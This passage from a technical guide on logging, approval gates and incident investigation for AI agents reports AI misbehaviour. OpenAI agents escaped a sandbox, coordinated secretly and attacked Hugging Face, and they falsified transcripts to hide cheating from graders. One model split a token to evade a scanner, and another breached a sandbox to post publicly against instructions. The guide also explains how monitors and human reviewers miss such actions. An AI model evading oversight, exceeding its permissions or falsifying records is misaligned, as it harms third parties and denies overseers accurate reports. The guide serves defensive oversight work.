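Tamper evidence conflicts with the duty to erase personal data on request. If the shop replaces r₂ with a placeholder, the placeholder's hash won't match h₂, and the chain breaks just as it would after tampering. Sharif's solution keeps the original hash in the placeholder so that a checker can accept the break.

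This creates a new weakness, because the chain still covers the deleted entry but not the placeholder. Someone could remove an embarrassing entry and claim that a customer had asked for the deletion. To guard against this, the shop can log every deletion in an entry at the end of the chain, along with the request and who approved it. A checker should then reject any placeholder without a matching entry.

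The leftover hash is also a privacy risk, since people can test guesses against it. A common remedy is to join a long random value to the content before hashing it, and to delete that value along with the content, which makes guessing impractical. But if a copy of the content turns up later, nobody can prove that it is genuine.

Another approach is to encrypt the content and chain only its fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that clears the encrypted content when its retention period ends but keeps the rows, so the chain can still be verified. Alternatively, the operator can destroy the key and leave the unreadable data in place. This doesn't work if a surviving key can regenerate the destroyed one. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event's key is derived from a key for its whole batch, so deleting the event's key has no effect while the batch key exists. They also say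 that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

NovaFabric's version of key destruction is experimental. It covers only runs where the operator identified the person at the time of recording, and it excludes binary files. It also doesn't allow keys to be destroyed during a legal hold, which is an order to preserve evidence. That makes sense for the records in dispute, but a single hold currently blocks every erasure, including those for customers who have nothing to do with the case.

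Write-once storage makes these choices urgent because the shop can't correct a mistake until the lock expires. If it locks a customer's readable letter for a year, it can't honour an erasure request during that year. It should lock only hashes and encrypted content, and keep the keys in ordinary storage. The keys need backups, since accidentally losing one destroys evidence. To erase a customer's content, the shop must delete both the key and its backups.

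## Recording without interrupting the agent, and when to interrupt

Saving an entry takes time, so the shop has to decide whether its agent should wait. With asynchronous recording, the agent carries on while the recorder holds new entries in memory and saves them in batches. The agent waits under synchronous recording, acting only after the recorder has confirmed the save. The shop can also add live alerts, checkpoints for undoing work, and gates, where the agent waits for a check or an approval.

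| Arrangement | Delay for the agent | What a crash loses | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered recording | Almost none | Every entry still in memory | None |
| Recording before each action | Milliseconds per save | The result of the action in progress | None directly, but the agent can't act without leaving an entry |
| Live alerts | None | Whatever the underlying recorder loses | Later actions, if somebody responds in time |
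| Checkpoints with rollback | Time to save the state | Work since the last checkpoint | Lasting damage to anything the checkpoint covers |
| Gates | Seconds for software, possibly hours for a person | The pending request, unless the harness saved it | The action itself, if the reviewer spots the problem |

An agent that takes 200 actions an hour takes one every 18 seconds on average, so a buffer that empties every five seconds will seldom hold more than one entry. But if the agent runs a command that crashes the machine, the entry for that command is probably still in the buffer, and it's the one an investigator most needs.

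Waiting for every save adds fairly little time. At the 85-millisecond median delay of Zhou's system, it adds roughly 17 seconds over 200 actions. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that saves each intended action before running it. In a timed test, an agent wrote, compiled and ran a tiny program in 30 seconds, producing about 80 kilobytes of log, including 70 kilobytes for the system prompt. Even with the log in a data store spread over several locations, the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

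Where a log is saved determines which failures it survives. One version that Balakrishnan and colleagues built keeps the log in memory and loses it in any crash. Another saves it to a database on the same machine, where it survives a restart but not the loss of the machine. A third uses remote storage, where the log survives both.

### Writing the entry before the action

If the recorder writes an entry only after the payment tool replies, a crash in between can leave a payment with no trace. Databases avoid this problem with write-ahead logging, which means saving a description of each change before making it. An agent's recorder can likewise save a write-ahead entry for the action the agent is about to take. For the $1,280 refund, the sequence would be:

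1. The harness writes "refund $1,280 on order 5520", with a unique key for this payment.
2. The log confirms that it has saved the entry.
3. The harness sends the payment request, including the key.
4. The payments service replies, and the harness writes the result.

If the harness crashes before the confirmation, no money has gone out. If it crashes after the confirmation but before writing the result, the record shows an intention with no outcome, and nobody can tell from it whether the customer got the refund. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process, and it has the same gap. Somebody has to check with the payments service whether the refund went through, or the harness has to retry in a way that can't pay twice. The key makes a safe retry possible, provided the service recognises it and returns the details of the first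 payment instead of making another.

After a crash, a database uses its log to finish or reverse each incomplete change, which is possible because every change has a known opposite. An agent may have been interrupted partway through a program it had just written, which has no ready-made opposite. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore don't rerun an interrupted action automatically. The restarted component logs that it has restarted, and the model reads the log and proposes commands to find out how far the action got. It can then propose finishing or undoing the work, and each proposal has to pass the same checks as any other action. They warn that this can't guarantee a clean recovery, since the model may misjudge the situation.

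A write-ahead entry may describe an action that a gate refused or a crash prevented, so an investigator who counted intended payments as completed ones would overstate what the agent did.

The shop can buffer log entries about the agent's reads and searches, then save them and wait for confirmation of the save before the agent takes any action that affects the outside world. The save should include the context behind the decision to act, or a crash could leave a record of a payment with no explanation of why the agent made it.

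### What rollback can repair

Checkpoints let an agent go back after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that can return a run to an earlier model call. It replays the steps before that call from the log, without calling the model or the tools again, and restores the agent's files to match. It then calls the model with the recorded messages, and the run continues live from there. The system restores only the files it tracks, so it would not reverse the refund.

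Even when a system's state can be copied, restoring it may do harm. If an agent starts deleting a live service at 12:30 and an engineer restores everything to noon, other people lose half an hour of work. The rollback should also leave the trace intact. Investigators need to see the abandoned steps and a new entry recording when the rollback happened and who ordered it.

### How recording can change the run

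Even a short recording delay can change the outcome. Suppose a fraud-checking agent places a hold on an account 50 milliseconds after the refund agent would normally have sent its payment. If a synchronous save delays the payment by 85 milliseconds, the hold arrives first and stops it, so the fault appears only when the recorder is off. Programmers call this a probe effect. A slow save can also push a call past its time limit and trigger a retry. The simplest precaution is to keep the recorder on in both testing and production, so that the timing is similar.

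A model may also behave differently if it can tell that something is checking its work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. One method was to abuse the way the harness shortens the context. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read, and OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers.

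The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the incident independently and found a similar pattern. The agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

These models were reacting to graders and security checks that they had to get past to succeed. That doesn't establish that a silent recorder would change a model's behaviour. A team could test this by running the same tasks with and without a line in the context that mentions the recorder.

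Even a recorder kept out of the agent's reach may not stay secret, because agents working inside a software company may come across the recorder's code. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind safeguards. A gate can't stay secret, because the agent learns about it from the first refusal.

### The cost of asking for approval

A gate can prevent harm that a recorder can only document, but it takes up people's time. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all takes

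200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

for each hour of the agent's work. A reviewer working flat out couldn't keep up with one agent. If only 2% of the actions are impossible to undo, such as payments and emails, the shop can gate those four and spend two minutes.

A more precise rule is to gate an action when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, L is the loss that rollback can't repair, and c is the loss caused by the pause. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents.

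If p = 0.001, q = 0.7 and c = $1 (the cost of 30 seconds of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour), the break-even loss is $1 / (0.001 × 0.7), or about $1,430. The gate prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $3.50 when L = $5,000, which justifies its cost, but only $0.35 when L = $500. By this rule, the shop was right to let the $1,280 refund through without review. The overpayment was $1,240, so a $1 review would have prevented an average loss of about 87 cents.

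The result depends heavily on q, and 0.7 turns out to be generous.

### How well people review

People approve nearly all the permission prompts they get from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Approving that many could be sensible if almost all the commands were safe, so we can't tell from an approval rate whether people are paying attention.

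Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With q = 0.136, the gate on a $5,000 loss saves an average of $0.68, which no longer covers its $1 cost. With q = 0.05, the loss would have to exceed $20,000 for the gate to pay for itself. The testers may have been less careful than programmers with their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. But even if programmers did three times as well as the testers, q would be only about 0.4.

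People also find ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything by running a script.

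People seem to review some approval requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also describe the decision in terms a person can judge. An approval gate on the refund could show "refund kettle and laptop" next to the customer's ticket, which mentions only the kettle. Someone who saw only the amount and the order number would have little reason to refuse.

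The approval should also apply only to what the reviewer saw. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that conditions can change between a check and the action. If another agent refunds the order while the request is waiting, the harness needs to check the order again before paying.

### Letting software review first

Both companies now use a model to review actions in place of the user. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands that its testers saw. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person.

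Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent can use. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

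With three interruptions instead of 720, it is more realistic to expect a careful answer each time. But the reviewing model is never shown actions inside the sandbox, and testers tricked it into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

Automated gates can be slow, too. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an older model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that includes malicious instructions hidden in the data. Without a gate, the attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time. A gate of fixed rules cut this to 1.4% but also blocked legitimate work. Adding a model that could override the rules let most of that work through, but tasks took 82% longer than with no gate. The 1.4% figure overstates the gate's effectiveness, because another model had helped write the rules after studying the older model's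 runs on the benchmark.

### Where the cost rule fails

The rule treats each gate separately, but every extra prompt makes a reviewer less likely to catch the next problem. The reviewer reaches the 50th prompt after 15 minutes of the agent's work if the shop gates everything, but after 12.5 hours if it gates four actions an hour. The harm that a tired reviewer later misses therefore counts against each prompt.

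The value of p is an average, and faults tend to come in clusters. Once the shop installs a summariser that drops the names of damaged items, the chance of a wrong refund is far above 0.001 in every run long enough to need a summary. A hundred overpayments of $1,240 cost $124,000, and the rule would allow each one. A limit on total refunds per day would catch this sooner than a gate on each refund.

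L is hard to estimate when the loss falls on somebody else or has no obvious ceiling. An estimate of the loss from a break-in at another company may be off by a factor of a thousand, even when the cost of the pause is known to within a few cents. It makes more sense to forbid actions that risk such losses, or always require approval for them, than to multiply guesses.

The rule also misses harm that comes from a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past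 the scanner. Each action might have passed a gate individually.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but the company gave no figures.

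OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. The misses included a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a shared computing system, which did no damage only because it timed out. The reruns also didn't always follow the same course as the originals, so the comparison is rough.

### The case for letting the agent continue

Agents often notice and fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on web and desktop tasks and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents recovered from without help. They fixed 55% of the errors in one set of browser and desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 33% in a second set of web tasks, typically within three. At 200 actions an hour, two steps take 36 seconds, so many of these errors would be fixed before a person could read an alert and work out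 what was wrong.

The agents were also more likely to recover from an error if they had recovered from one of the same type earlier in the run. They fixed 76% of these errors, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first recovery helps with the second. If so, interrupting the agent would deprive it of useful experience. But some types of error may just be easier to fix than others.

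Nobody intervened in any of these runs, so the results don't show whether help would have worked better. Some recoveries were slow, and the longest took 78 steps. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, it missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agent never fixed. An operator who stepped in only when the program predicted failure would not step in for those errors.

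A typical error in this dataset is typing an airport code into the wrong box, which is easy to correct. For mistakes like this, passive recording is better than interrupting because the agent can recover on its own, and the log keeps the evidence if it doesn't. Reviewers can also save their attention for actions that matter.

### The case for stopping it

Some actions need to be interrupted because neither a later correction by the agent nor a complete log can undo them. OpenAI told the same persistent model to post its benchmark results only in the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could post there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

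The Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on the response to an alert. The agents had been leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using this message board about a month before the first alert in June. The team had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

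On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network for ways in. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July, when their heavy traffic took the service offline.

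A second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the add-ons that let the agents run commands. They took the service down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the leaders of incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet again and set up a new message board, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face.

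The first alert therefore came two weeks before the break-in. Responders investigated it, correctly identified the source and let the agents continue. More detailed logging might have revealed the administrator access sooner, but they already knew that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody had intended.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It claims that the current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the meantime. An extra day's warning would also help little if staff responded as they did in June.

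The new response rules may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June responders would presumably have had to pause the test, since they had confirmed that the activity was real.

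OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. A pause within the first hour could have prevented most of that, but an alert left unread overnight would have been seen too late.

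## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

Once somebody has stopped the agents, investigators have to work out what happened from the records that survive. One person can read the whole trace of a refund run in an afternoon. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left records of more than a thousand agents on several companies' machines, and agents had falsified some of those records. The same procedure suits both cases:

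1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
2. List every source and what each one leaves out.
3. Put all the clocks on one time.
4. Merge entries that describe the same event.
5. Build a timeline.
6. Label the events, and store the labels separately from the events.
7. Read a sample in full.
8. Check the result against a record the agents did not control.
9. State how much of the activity the evidence covers.

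*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry that followed nearly all of these steps. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as this investigation. Hugging Face had published a forensic timeline in July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary.

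### The course of the incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the 898 tasks seem impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them met on the message board. They soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get round it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, largely to try to find out how the scorer worked.

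| Time (UTC) | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board | Wijk and colleagues |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in an outside company's sandbox, which becomes their base | OpenAI |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares Hugging Face credentials that it found on the public web | OpenAI |
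| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns confidential data | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators | Wijk and colleagues |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | Schneier |

Nobody has publicly explained why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them.

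### Scope and access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI responded. The previous section covers the earlier alerts.

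Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth to nine researchers. They had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that the investigators also used to analyse the records. The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

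### Preserving and listing the records

Repairs can destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI replaced its compromised package service with a fresh copy, which erased the message board that agents had been using. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old service's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

OpenAI copied the new board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had administrator access to the machines that held it, so they could have deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to delete messages but no successful deletions, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the board much. An earlier copy would have made this more certain.

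With the records safe, investigators can list the sources. This is the list for the Hugging Face case:

| Source | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the main message board | 1.2 million entries | Messages sent by other routes, and possible deletions |
| About 1,300 transcripts | Agents' actions, tool results and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) | Times of individual actions, lost or cut-off passages, and some false tool results |
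| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions | Anything that Hugging Face could not recover |
| OpenAI's table of events | Exact times for key events | Events that OpenAI left out |

One source can expose a gap in another. Some agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) reverted to an earlier state during the run. This removed the agents' recent activity from their transcripts and memory, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it had found messages it didn't remember sending.

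The list should also give the rule used to select the records. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which mostly finds what the searcher already knows about. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set. These were the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the board's address. That rule is easier to assess because it clearly leaves out agents that never touched the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the board would be in the data only if the first search had caught it.

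### Aligning clocks and merging duplicates

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these in the time available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a dated reply from a web server, and estimated the rest:

t(k) = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

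Here k is an entry's position in the transcript, and k₁ and k₂ are the positions of the nearest entries before and after it with known times t₁ and t₂. Suppose entry 200 happened at 10:00 and entry 260 at 10:30. The formula assumes that every entry takes equally long, so it puts entry 220 at 10:10. But if the first command after entry 200 ran for 20 minutes and the other entries were spread evenly over the remaining 10, entry 220 happened at about 10:23.

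To test the method, the investigators hid some of the known times and estimated them from the neighbouring times. They also compared their estimates with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Most estimates were quite accurate, but the method can't show which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart. It also produced at least one impossible order, in which an agent seemed to have falsified a tool result before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues think this event was misdated, out of order or wrongly labelled.

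Merging matters because raw entry counts can exaggerate activity. Agents had to split files into pieces to post them, so about 1.05 million of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 5,900 files. After merging, the board held over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face similarly grouped its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Investigators should merge entries only if they describe the same event. Two agents that independently tried the same command performed two actions, and so did one agent that tried it twice. If two recorders captured one action, the timeline should show one event with both records attached, in case they differ.

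### Labels can create disagreements

OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in Wijk and colleagues' account. In the transcript, the agent that founded the board spent about seven hours creating test entries as it explored the package service before it left a note asking other agents for help. The accounts probably differ because OpenAI dated the first entry, while Wijk and colleagues dated the first message meant for another agent. A timeline can avoid this confusion by recording "created an entry" as the event and "first message" as somebody's label for it.

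Broad labels need written definitions, because figures based on them mean little otherwise. By a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with a looser definition came to around 50%. Both figures could be correct, since they use different definitions.

Investigators can misread even a name. During their first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

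### Reading with unreliable AI readers

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 of them at 330 tokens a minute. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts section by section, picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators checked selected passages, but the AI-written analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so they often had to rely on it without checking it.

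Wijk and colleagues call these readers "often-unreliable" and describe several failures. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary had made the behaviour sound too alarming, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

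That example suggests that the readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The readers also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. A second model from a different developer could have labelled some of the same transcripts, which would at least have shown where the two models' readings differed.

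People can measure a reader's errors by checking random samples of both the transcripts it flagged and those it passed over:

estimated total = F × p + U × m

The estimated number of cases is F × p + U × m, where F is the number of transcripts flagged, p is the share of those that people confirm, U is the number not flagged, and m is the share of those in which people find the behaviour. The search for falsified tool results flagged 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Suppose people confirmed all 96, then read 100 of the other 1,204 and found two more cases. The estimate would rise from 96 to 96 + 1,204 × 0.02, or about 120.

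Both checks matter. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. The search for falsified results missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew about.

Small random samples often miss rare events. If 1% of transcripts contain a behaviour, a sample of 30 has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing it. Wijk and colleagues used samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for some early searches, including the one on whether agents knew they were breaking the rules. Those samples were enough to show that many did, but they could easily have missed a rare exception.

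### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool results that agents had falsified. In some, the transcript shows a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, though a skilful falsification would be designed to be hard to find. Their best argument against undetected cases is that agents would probably have gone through stages of increasing skill before they could falsify a result without leaving a trace, and the search found none of the intermediate stages.

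The two reports don't explain how these 96 transcripts fit with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed affected its graders' or monitors' logs. OpenAI may have meant that no agent changed a log entry after it was recorded, and Wijk and colleagues didn't find any such changes either. But a recorder can accurately store a false result from a compromised tool. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been referring to different logs.

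### Checking against the other side's records

The remedy is a record from a machine that the agents did not control. Hugging Face's reconstruction relied only partly on such records. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, its investigators recovered the actions from logs in the outside sandbox, where the agents had full control, and then matched them with logs from Hugging Face's own platform. The platform logs are the more valuable check, although agents also gained deep access to some of Hugging Face's systems.

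OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face when the two companies' records matched. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, names OpenAI's discovery as his favourite detail. The match depended on both companies having kept exact identifiers.

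Wijk and colleagues' approximate times for the shared credentials, the first disclosure of data and the first command are all within ten minutes of OpenAI's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the accounts were independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI drew on Wijk and colleagues' work.

The daily pattern is better evidence because it comes from different records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of actions for each day from 9 to 13 July: 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. Actions peaked on 11 July, the same day as messages on the agents' board. The transcripts also show agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

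On other points, investigators could use one side's records to correct the other's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", and the later summary refers throughout to "the agent". From outside, hundreds of agents sharing tools and a base can look like one attacker. Investigators could count them only from OpenAI's transcripts and the message board.

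Hugging Face also inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack the same way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI readers examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The readers found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier runs. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier runs for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence that the scorer was a motive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was the main one.

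One difference remains unexplained. OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials in the discovery of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

### What each finding rests on

The accounts differ on motive partly because they rely on different kinds of evidence. Actions show what agents did, messages show what they told one another, and the chain of thought contains the reasons they wrote down, which may differ from what determined their behaviour. The main findings of Wijk and colleagues divide as follows.

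| Finding | Main evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Actions in the transcripts | An AI reader decided what counted as joining, and some agents may have taken part only briefly |
| At least 96 transcripts contain false tool results | Actions and their results | Subtle cases may be missing |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Messages, traced to transcripts | Some messages went by other routes |
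| One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments in its active periods | Messages | The figure compares two different ways of counting assignments |
| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | Chain of thought | Nobody checked the labels closely |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Chain of thought | Early searches covered few transcripts |
| Agents seldom tried to deceive human reviewers | Little sign of it in the chain of thought or actions | An agent could deceive someone without writing about it |

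Some conclusions combine all three. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the request, reasoning that the email would be social engineering, and the first agent then wrote that it should not send it. The messages establish that the veto happened, and the explanation for it comes from the chain of thought.

### Stating coverage

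Investigators can estimate how complete one record is by taking a random sample from another and looking for each item in the first. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that sent it. On their second visit, they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the first set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity relevant to the attack.

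OpenAI then supplied the larger set. This time an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and record a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, a result of 93 is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%.

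These figures apply only to the board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package service. Agents also shared files elsewhere, and nobody has measured how much. A message test reveals little about agents that read the board without posting.

Investigators can rule out an event only for the activity their logs cover. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that nothing left the system. Similarly, the finding that no agent tried to alert a human applies only to the transcripts the investigators had, which are missing nearly a tenth of the activity.

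### How independent the investigators were

The terms of the inquiry are open to criticism. OpenAI set the dates and decided which data to hand over. The investigators worked on its premises, using its model and credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. A private version contained over 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the rest are paraphrased or omitted.

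Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond the credits, and they state in the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. But they "stand by" their substantive claims.

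The report contains findings that OpenAI can't have welcomed, and the investigators' doubts about the first transcripts led to a much fuller set. But some redactions prevent readers from checking the work. For example, one calculation suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. Wijk and colleagues believe this overstates the lost activity and estimate it at 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons.

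OpenAI was also free to refuse further data. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader dataset that would have let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI preferred to continue with what it had shared, because assembling the rest would take substantial time. It supplied the larger dataset only after the coverage test showed how much was missing.

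## Finding the responsible step by replay

A timeline shows an engineer the order of events but not which one to fix. In the run with the damaged kettle, the summariser dropped the word "kettle" at step 4, the model requested a $1,280 refund at step 5, and the payment tool sent it at step 6. To find out which step caused the overpayment, the engineer can change one step, rerun the agent from there, and check whether the shop still overpays.

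### Defining the responsible step

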